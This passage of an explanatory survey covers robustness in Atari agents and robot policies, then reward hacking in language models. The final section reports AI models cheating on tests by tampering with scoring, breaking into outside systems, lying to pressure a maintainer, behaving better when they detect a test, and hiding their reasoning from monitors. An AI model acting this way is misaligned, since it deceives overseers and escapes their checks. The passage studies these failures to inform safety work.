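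In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to 15 Atari games that they had rewritten as modern software. Agents again lost points under most changes, including some that made the games simpler. The researchers acknowledge that some changes alter the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy, and recommend reporting different kinds of change separately. The distinction matters for the claim of misalignment, because an agent should change its strategy when a former bonus becomes a penalty.

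The rewritten games also make it faster to test the most obvious remedy, which is to vary colours, positions and rules throughout training instead of only in the final test. An agent can train on 100 million steps from pixels in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Delfosse and colleagues also suggest using the games to test whether multimodal language models, which bring general knowledge from outside the game, adapt to such changes without extra training.

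## 2017–2026: robot policies at larger scale and under small changes

Since 2017, robot researchers have deliberately varied training conditions because real robots encounter unplanned changes in their surroundings.

### Domain randomization

The QUT group's reaching policy had failed on images from a real camera. To address this kind of failure, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, covered the simulated objects in random textures that looked nothing like real ones, rather than making the simulator more realistic. The idea behind this technique, called *domain randomization*, is that if the training images vary enough, a real image may be just one more variation to the network.

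Tobin and colleagues trained a network only on such images, with no real ones, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm, even when clutter surrounded or partly hid them. This was accurate enough for a robot to pick objects out of clutter. The PR2's pose predictor had been about as accurate, but that was not enough to push a block through a matching hole. The network only located objects and did not choose the robot's movements.

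Engineers can also randomize the physics. *Friction* and *weight* are typical settings to vary, and the policy then learns to do well on average:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is one random version of the simulator and $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in it.

OpenAI used domain randomization in 2018 to train a robot hand to handle objects with its fingers. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), the policy worked on the physical hand without further training. Progressive networks had needed about four hours of training on a real arm for a simple reaching task.

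The hand's policy used a network with memory, which helps because the policy's input doesn't specify which version of the simulator it is in. With memory, the network can adjust its grip based on how the object has moved so far, instead of having to use the same grip for slippery and rough objects.

Domain randomization still depends on people choosing what to vary and by how much. Engineers usually calibrate the simulator against the real robot first, so that the randomized versions are likely to include something close to reality.

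### Vision-language-action models

Most of the best-known recent robot policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). Developers start with a network already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it to control robots. The resulting model receives camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen", and it outputs movements.

One of the newest is π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence, whose researchers include Levine and Finn from the PR2 project. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how they trained it. The PR2's network also learned by imitation, but from different teachers and on a very different scale:

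| | PR2 network (2015) | π0.7 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 92,000 | About 5 billion |
| Starting point | First-layer filters from ImageNet | A pretrained vision-language model |
| What it imitates | Local controllers that know the target's position | Mainly people operating robots, plus earlier policies |
| Tasks per network | One | Many |
| Output | Torques for one time step | A short sequence of movements |

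The training objective is to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{t-T:t},\,C_t)\right]$$

The network $\pi_\theta$ receives recent observations $o_{t-T:t}$ and a prompt $C_t$, and predicts the sequence of actions $a_{t:t+H}$. No reward appears in this formula.

People do the same task in different ways, which causes trouble for simple imitation. If half of them move the gripper 10 cm to the left of a cup and half move it 10 cm to the right, the average movement goes straight into the cup. VLAs often avoid this with *flow matching*. In training, the program mixes a recorded action $a$ with random noise $\omega$:

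$$a_\eta = \eta\, a + (1-\eta)\,\omega$$

The network learns to predict the difference between the noise and the action. To move the robot, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted difference in small steps. Depending on the starting noise, the robot can go to the left or the right of the cup, but rarely to the middle.

Ai and colleagues also trained π0.7 on failed attempts and clumsy demonstrations. To keep it from copying these, they labelled each recording with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. The user can then ask for fast, high-quality work without mistakes.

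π0.7 can reportedly operate an espresso machine and follow instructions in kitchens it had not been trained in. It also folded a T-shirt with a robot, although its training data had no examples of that robot folding laundry. It did as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with the same robot.

### Adding reinforcement learning

A policy that only imitates people is unlikely to become much faster or more reliable than they are. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) therefore added RL to an earlier Physical Intelligence model. The robot practises a task, a person sometimes takes over to correct it, and people record whether each attempt succeeded.

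The reward is −1 for each step, with a large extra penalty at the end of a failed attempt. A second network learns to predict the return, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps remaining. The program then calculates the *advantage* of what the robot did over the next $N$ steps:

$$A_t = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} r_{t+i} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the network predicts that a shirt will take another 100 steps to fold. Ten steps later, it predicts 80 more. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the robot has saved ten steps. If the robot instead drops the shirt during those ten steps and the prediction rises to 130, the advantage is −10 − 130 + 100 = −40.

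The program labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, then trains the policy to imitate every action, with the label as an input. When the robot is in use, the program gives the policy the positive label. The prediction network learns from the actual outcomes of attempts, so it avoids DQN's problem of training on its own estimates.

This more than doubled the number of successes per hour on the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Nobody had to write a formula for a well-folded shirt or track the shirt's position, as the 2015 method would have required.

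### What other makers report

In November 2026, NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2, a *world action model*, which also learns to predict how its actions will change its surroundings. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that the model completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without demonstrations of those tasks. Its average success rate was 71% after one demonstration per task and 95% after five. The 95% is better evidence of useful skill than the 40 completed tasks, since a task counts as completed even if the model succeeds only once in many attempts. One company has used RL in simulation to train GR00T 2 further to swap Ethernet cables with a robot arm.

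Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 can control a whole humanoid robot. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), a smaller model in the same family, On-Device 2, can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Parada also writes that transferring skills between bodies "remains incredibly difficult".

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports that with more data per task, the smaller model's success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on one new robot and from 24.4% to 75.6% on another. The previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%. Adaptation has improved a great deal, but the adapted robots still failed in about a quarter to a half of their attempts.

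### Small changes to a familiar test

These reports include little about what happens when someone moves a camera or starts the arm in a different position. Independent researchers have tested this mostly with LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks such as putting groceries in a basket. Many VLAs succeed in more than 90% of attempts, but the standard test uses the same tasks, objects and scenes as the training data, with only tiny shifts in the objects' starting positions.

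Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of the test at a time. These are success rates for four of their ten models, without further training:

| Model | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Lighting | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 73.2% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 72.3% |
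| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 34.3% |

The models' original scores are within three percentage points, but their scores differ widely once the conditions change. A wrist camera helped OpenVLA-OFT because the researchers moved only the external camera.

Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were large. They moved the outside camera up to twice as far away and, in other tests, swung it a long way round the scene. A person would still recognise the objects, but a robot might reasonably need recalibration. The collapse in performance when only the arm's starting pose changed is harder to excuse, because a working robot may well start a task from a different position.

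#### Instructions that made little difference

The models coped fairly well with reworded instructions, but apparently because they often ignored instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on one set of ten tasks and dropped significantly only on the longest tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where training had always involved the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to pick up the soup.

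This is a shortcut like the one in Pong, where agents followed the opponent's paddle. If a scene always appears with the same task in training, the network can choose the right movement without using the instruction.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found similar behaviour. They told a robot to pick up a bottle of salad dressing, then tried several changes:

- With a can of alphabet soup in place of the bottle, the robot picked up the soup.
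- With the bottle removed, it closed its gripper on empty space where the bottle usually stood.
- With a meaningless string of letters as the instruction, it picked up the salad dressing anyway.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models memorise movements. A robot grasping when no object is there is weak evidence for this, because every demonstration included something to grasp, so the robot never learned when not to. Moving the object is a better test, because a correct action still exists. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 simulator distance units from its usual place, and the arm often went to the old position. The newer π0.5 still worked with larger shifts, and it succeeded 38% of the time on one set of tasks where the other two always failed.

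#### Newer models

More varied training helps with some changes much more than others. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful attempts in varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting pose was changed.

Models from 2026 do better on the same benchmark. The table compares two models from the original study with three newer ones, as reported by *RoboSeed* (2026), *E0.5* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026):

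| Model | Starting pose | Camera | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 6.0% | 13.8% | 85.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 31.9% | 56.4% | 88.7% |
| ABot-M0 | 60.8% | 65.7% | 94.9% |
| E0.5 | 83.7% | 84.4% | 98.5% |
| ΔWAM | 96.2% | 60.9% | 86.8% |

ΔWAM rarely fails when the starting pose changes, but it fails in about two out of five attempts when the camera moves or the objects are rearranged. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that another 2026 model, w²VLA, lost only 1.6 percentage points in success rate under new lighting and none when the instructions were reworded, but succeeded in just 9.8% of attempts with a moved camera.

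Developers could also design these models with LIBERO-Plus in mind, so a test with different changes is a useful check. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested seven VLAs with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of attempts without disturbances, but the averages fell to between 40% and 63% with them.

Blocking part of the camera's view lowered the models' success rates the most, to about a third of their original level on average. Errors in the reported position of the robot's hand lowered them to 39% of the original level, and delayed movements lowered them to 48%. Adding distracting text to the instruction reduced two models' success rates almost to zero, while the other five models kept most of their performance.

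Part of the overall drop may come from the test itself. One model kept about 68% of its original success rate under motion blur, whether the blur was mild or strong, so something other than blur may have caused the loss. The results are better evidence of which disturbances matter most than of how often a robot would fail in use.

### Physical Atari

All of these tests took place in simulation, where two copies of a robot are exactly alike. In June 2026, Javed, Modayil and colleagues at Keen Technologies tested how much the differences between real copies matter. For *Physical Atari*, they built a robot that plays Atari games with a real joystick.

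Three small motors move the joystick and press its button. A separate device runs the ALE and shows the game on a 5-inch screen, which a camera films. Square markers in the corners of the screen let the software find and straighten the picture, so the camera does not need to be in exactly the same place every time. More markers beside the game show when the agent has earned or lost a point. The system costs less than $1,000 to build.

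This game keeps running while the agent chooses a move, whereas an ordinary emulator waits. About 165 milliseconds pass between a change on the screen and the joystick's response, not counting the time the network needs. That delay is roughly a person's reaction time, or about ten frames of the game.

The learning method is a descendant of DQN, with a replay memory, a target network and occasional random moves. It differs in a few ways that suit a physical robot:

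- The network receives a summary of the agent's recent actions, which helps because a movement may still be under way when the next picture arrives.
- A quarter of each training batch consists of the newest experience.
- Each training target adds up the rewards from 12 steps before relying on the network's own estimate.

The agent learned Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo, training for about five and a half hours on each. The group repeated every experiment at least four times, for a total of nearly 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene. "Learned" here means only that the average reward rose; the agent did not necessarily match a human player.

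#### A second, identical robot

In the next experiment, Javed and colleagues trained policies for six hours on each game. They then tested each policy on the robot and joystick it had trained with, and on a second set of the same design.

The policies did worse on the second robot in all six games, especially those where timing mattered most. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. At 60 frames a second, a joystick that responds 17 milliseconds later puts the paddle one frame behind.

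The group let the agent keep learning after the switch on two of the games, and its performance improved. They conclude that robots need to keep adapting on the machine they actually use.

The robot and the joystick changed together, so the experiment does not show which one caused the trouble. The policies had also only ever controlled one robot. Google's grasping network had trained on data from many arms, and training on several joystick robots might have helped here too, but the group did not try this.

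### What has changed since 2015

Newer methods have removed several of the PR2's limits. A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns many tasks from recordings of people and can improve through practice without anyone measuring where the objects are. Changing the background now has little effect on the better models' performance, and robots can fold clothes and work in kitchens they have not seen before.

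Hidden objects remain a problem, as the LIBERO-MOR results show, although π0.7, unlike the PR2, receives a short history of images. Moved cameras and new robot bodies also still cause failures. The main advance in handling these two changes is that retraining takes less data, but this helps only if someone notices that the robot needs retraining.

More data probably explains much but not all of the progress. The newer models also have different designs and far more weights, and their developers' tests rarely separate the effects of data, design and size. In one of the clearer cases, extra training on more varied data fixed OpenVLA-OFT's failures when the camera was moved, but not when the starting pose changed.

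### When the failure is physical

A robot with an average success rate of 95% that attempts 200 tasks a day will fail about ten times a day. Some failures, such as spilling hot coffee, cannot be undone. Most of the tests above count a harmless missed grasp and a collision as the same failure, so they do not measure how dangerous those ten failures would be. Google DeepMind says it also tracks collision rates and the quality of movement on particular robots.

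The second joystick robot matters for safety testing. If a policy performs differently on two machines of the same design, testing it on one is not enough to approve it for the other. An earlier test is also not enough after someone replaces a worn part or knocks a camera out of position.

Further learning can correct such errors, but only after the robot has made some of them. Amin and colleagues have people take over when an attempt goes wrong. This can prevent the worst outcomes and shows the robot how to recover, but they note that it is disruptive and that even experts do not always do it well. There may be a subtler problem too. If a person rescues an attempt and it then succeeds, the prediction network could learn that the situation before the rescue was safer than it was.

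Google DeepMind therefore recommends several layers of protection. One model judges whether an instruction is safe, conventional controllers limit force and avoid collisions, and the robot's hardware has its own safety mechanisms. Parada reports that the reasoning model can stop a robot when someone comes too close. But that model also relies on learned vision, so a blocked or displaced camera could affect both the robot's movement and the decision to stop.

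Simple rules outside the network avoid this dependence. The joystick robot's software constantly checks the current in each motor. If the current exceeds 1.2 amperes, the software stops that motor where it is and cuts its power for a millisecond, whatever the network has commanded. This rule protects only the motors. A robot working near people would need similar limits on force and speed, measured by sensors that do not depend on the policy's camera.

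## 2024–2026: score exploitation in language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model that writes and runs code can sometimes change the software that scores its work, whereas the policy on the joystick robot could not change the software that protected its motors. Such tampering has become a practical problem since 2024, because developers now train the leading language models by RL on tasks that a program scores.

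In a typical task, the model writes a program. Tests run the program on chosen inputs, and the model earns a reward if the outputs match the right answers. The test score has the same role as the game score in Atari and is just as incomplete, since a program can pass the tests without working on any other inputs.

### Cheating on tests by OpenAI's o3

The most detailed early evidence comes from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR tested o3, an OpenAI model, on programming and AI research tasks, and looked for runs in which the model tampered with the scoring or copied an answer stored in the scoring software instead of solving the problem.

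On one set of tasks, the model exploited the scoring in 0.7% of runs. On another, it did so in roughly 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often, and on one task in that set it did so every time. In the second set the model could read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass. Those tasks may also have been harder, so the comparison does not show how much being able to read the scoring function mattered.

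METR then asked o3 whether one of its plans matched what the user wanted. It answered "no" all ten times, although on some other tasks it reliably answered that its exploit was acceptable. An answer given afterwards does not prove that the model had considered the user's wishes while working. Better evidence comes from a small pilot in which OpenAI shared some of o3's private reasoning. In the cases that METR's software had flagged, the reasoning described the exploit much as the final output did.

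METR also tried adding a sentence or two to the instructions for one task and counted how often the model's first response included a plan to exploit the scoring:

| Added to the instructions | Runs with such a plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 of 20 |
| Please do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Please do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

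Twenty runs are too few to rank these instructions, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. Among the people METR had paid to do well on its tasks, it knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way, though a few had used simpler tricks, such as starting the clock late.

### More elaborate exploits, mixed evidence on frequency

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models exploit their tests in more sophisticated ways. It starts with the circling boat and the robot hand in front of the camera, and ends with exploits that require many steps and substantial planning.

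In June 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming software, had a model check 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a well-known programming test. The checking model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. In July, OpenAI models taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, and those of several other victims, apparently to cheat on the test.

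These cases show how recent models can exploit their scoring but, like Krakovna's list of game exploits, not how often they do. Newer models also have more opportunities because developers give them internet access and let them work for longer, which may explain some of the growth in the exploits' sophistication.

Rogero found conflicting evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor's study and a benchmark called ImpossibleBench both found that they do, except for OpenAI's GPT models in Cursor's study and Claude in ImpossibleBench. A third study, SpecBench, found less cheating in more capable models.

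A simple calculation suggests how all of them could be right. Suppose a model earns 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, so training favours whichever approach passes more often. These numbers are invented:

| Model and task | Honest attempt passes | Exploit passes | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, easy task | 90% | 30% | Honest work |
| Weaker model, hard task | 10% | 30% | The exploit |
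| Stronger model, same hard task | 80% | 60% | Honest work |
| Stronger model, harder task | 20% | 60% | The exploit |

The stronger model is better at both honest work and cheating, so how often it cheats depends on the difficulty of the task. Similarly, in Road Runner, dying on purpose helped the agent only while it was still bad at Level 2. Consistent with this account, the review cites a finding that models that do not cheat on standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions. If developers keep giving better models harder work, greater ability alone will not end the problem.

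### What else the models learn

When cheating succeeds in training, reinforcement learning makes it more likely in future, a claim Rogero calls "almost tautologically true". It is less obvious whether the model is learning a handful of tricks or a general tendency to do whatever the grader rewards.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained o3 to accept certain statements about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading program would reward, then tested it where the two conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as its training progressed. The test resembles moving the coin in CoinRun because both separate two goals that usually earn the same reward.

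According to Rogero's summary of Anthropic's November 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so someone who tested such a model only by chatting with it could have missed the problem.

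The researchers had more success with *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions permit the model to exploit the test. Normally, rewarding a model for cheating also rewards it for disobeying instructions. With permission, the model can earn the same reward while following instructions, so training should not strengthen disobedience in general. The reason the method works is still poorly understood, and later research found gaps in it. The researchers recommend it as one protection among several.

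### Lower rates in the newest models

Companies' own tests suggest some progress. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for tasks that have no honest solution. Any pass on such a task has to come from an exploit. The percentages are rates of cheating:

| Model | Coding | Coding, told not to cheat | Using a computer | Using a computer, told not to cheat |
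|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Telling the models not to cheat made little difference to Opus 4.6 and may have increased its cheating on the computer tasks. The same instruction cut Mythos Preview's cheating rate by almost half in one test and by more than two thirds in the other, but the model still cheated on a fifth of the coding tasks.

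After the Hugging Face attacks, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra did this in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol when tested without the safeguards used in the released product. This is a large improvement on the behaviour the test was built to catch, though a model could still do badly on other kinds of exploit. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports an impression, rather than a measurement, that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly", which may differ from what the user wants.

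A small outside test of Anthropic's newest model gives a stronger reason for caution. The LessWrong user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a set of tasks that deliberately offer a way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model. On one task where it did cheat, peralice then added a line saying that the task was part of a test of behaviour:

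| Model | Original task | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the result holds up, a model that can recognise a test will look more honest in it than it really is. Leike and colleagues had designed their absent-supervisor gridworld to expose the same weakness.

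Anthropic's own figures suggest the same difficulty. Its researchers examined the model's internal activity during a large set of behavioural tests. In 43% of transcripts, they found signs that Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

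### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences and recently joined OpenAI's board, spoke about these risks in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field summarizes the argument as being that training gives models an incentive to get high scores instead of teaching them to help people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

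Christiano's main example was a Claude agent given a challenge in a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. When a software maintainer stood in its way, the agent lied and invented a second user to pressure the maintainer. This is a different failure from exploiting a badly designed score, though training that rewards only finishing the task could encourage both.

Christiano told Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave about a one in three chance that developers will have built superintelligence by the end of that year if there is no slowdown. The takeover estimate therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Cheating on tests supports one part of the argument, that training can produce models that act against their developers' wishes, but it provides little evidence about whether such models could overpower people.

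Anthropic's assessment of its own models is much less alarming. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company's reports, tentatively agreed with "low" for the next model.

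Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding its models safe enough to release. But its position contradicts Christiano's less than it seems to, because it was judging particular existing models and he was forecasting what developers might build next. Anthropic also accepts part of his case, writing in a later post on the cybersecurity incidents that reducing reward hacking in RL becomes harder as models advance.

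In 2025 METR considered the cheating fairly harmless up to then, because the exploits were obvious and the model described them openly. It thought that more training on following instructions, in more varied settings, might be enough to remove the behaviour. METR also considered the situations in which such cheating could do serious damage rather contrived, but that part of its assessment no longer holds after the attacks on Hugging Face.

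### How far the comparison with Atari holds

Optimisation still produces whatever behaviour the measure rewards, and some recent cases closely resemble the old ones. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to Rogero's account of OpenAI's explanation, the company had trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and this model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train new models, which strengthened the habit. As with the boat in the lagoon, the behaviour did not require deception.

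The early remedies carry over only in part. The gridworlds compared the reward with a hidden measure of success, and programmers can similarly hide some tests from a coding agent. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tried this along with a check for edited test files and a language model that judged the agent's work. The judging model was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. Hidden tests check whether a program works, so they can't detect a working solution that the agent copied.

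Correcting a flawed score also helps less with language models than it did in the gridworld boat race, where one added penalty made the exploit worthless. Making tests harder to exploit does reduce cheating, but Rogero describes models that looked for another way to cheat when developers blocked the first. A designer can check all eight tiles of a gridworld but can't check everything a model could do with a computer and an internet connection.

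The largest difference is in what the agent can represent. The CoastRunners agent had no notion of a race or of what its designers wanted, so ignorance could explain its behaviour. Clark and Amodei hoped that an agent trained on many games might infer that the point of a race is to finish. Language models can make that inference easily. Yet o3 could state that one of its plans violated the user's intention, and on another task it planned to cheat in most runs even when asked not to. Better information about what people want is therefore not enough to prevent cheating if training rewards the model for ignoring it.

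An Atari exploit also worked only in its own game, so the network that looped through Krull had learned nothing it could use against another scoring system. o3, by contrast, received no reward for its scores in METR's tests, so its cheating there must have come from habits it learned earlier. METR even saw it search for stored answers in a task that had none.

Language gives developers two tools that Atari researchers lacked. They can tell a model not to cheat, which had some effect on Mythos Preview, and they can read its written reasoning for signs of a planned exploit. But developers can easily make the second tool unreliable. If they penalise a model whenever a monitor finds such a plan, they also reward it for cheating in ways the monitor misses, and in experiments models have learned to hide their reasoning while continuing to cheat. METR suggests using the monitor to find the flaw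 in the scoring and fixing that instead of penalising the model.
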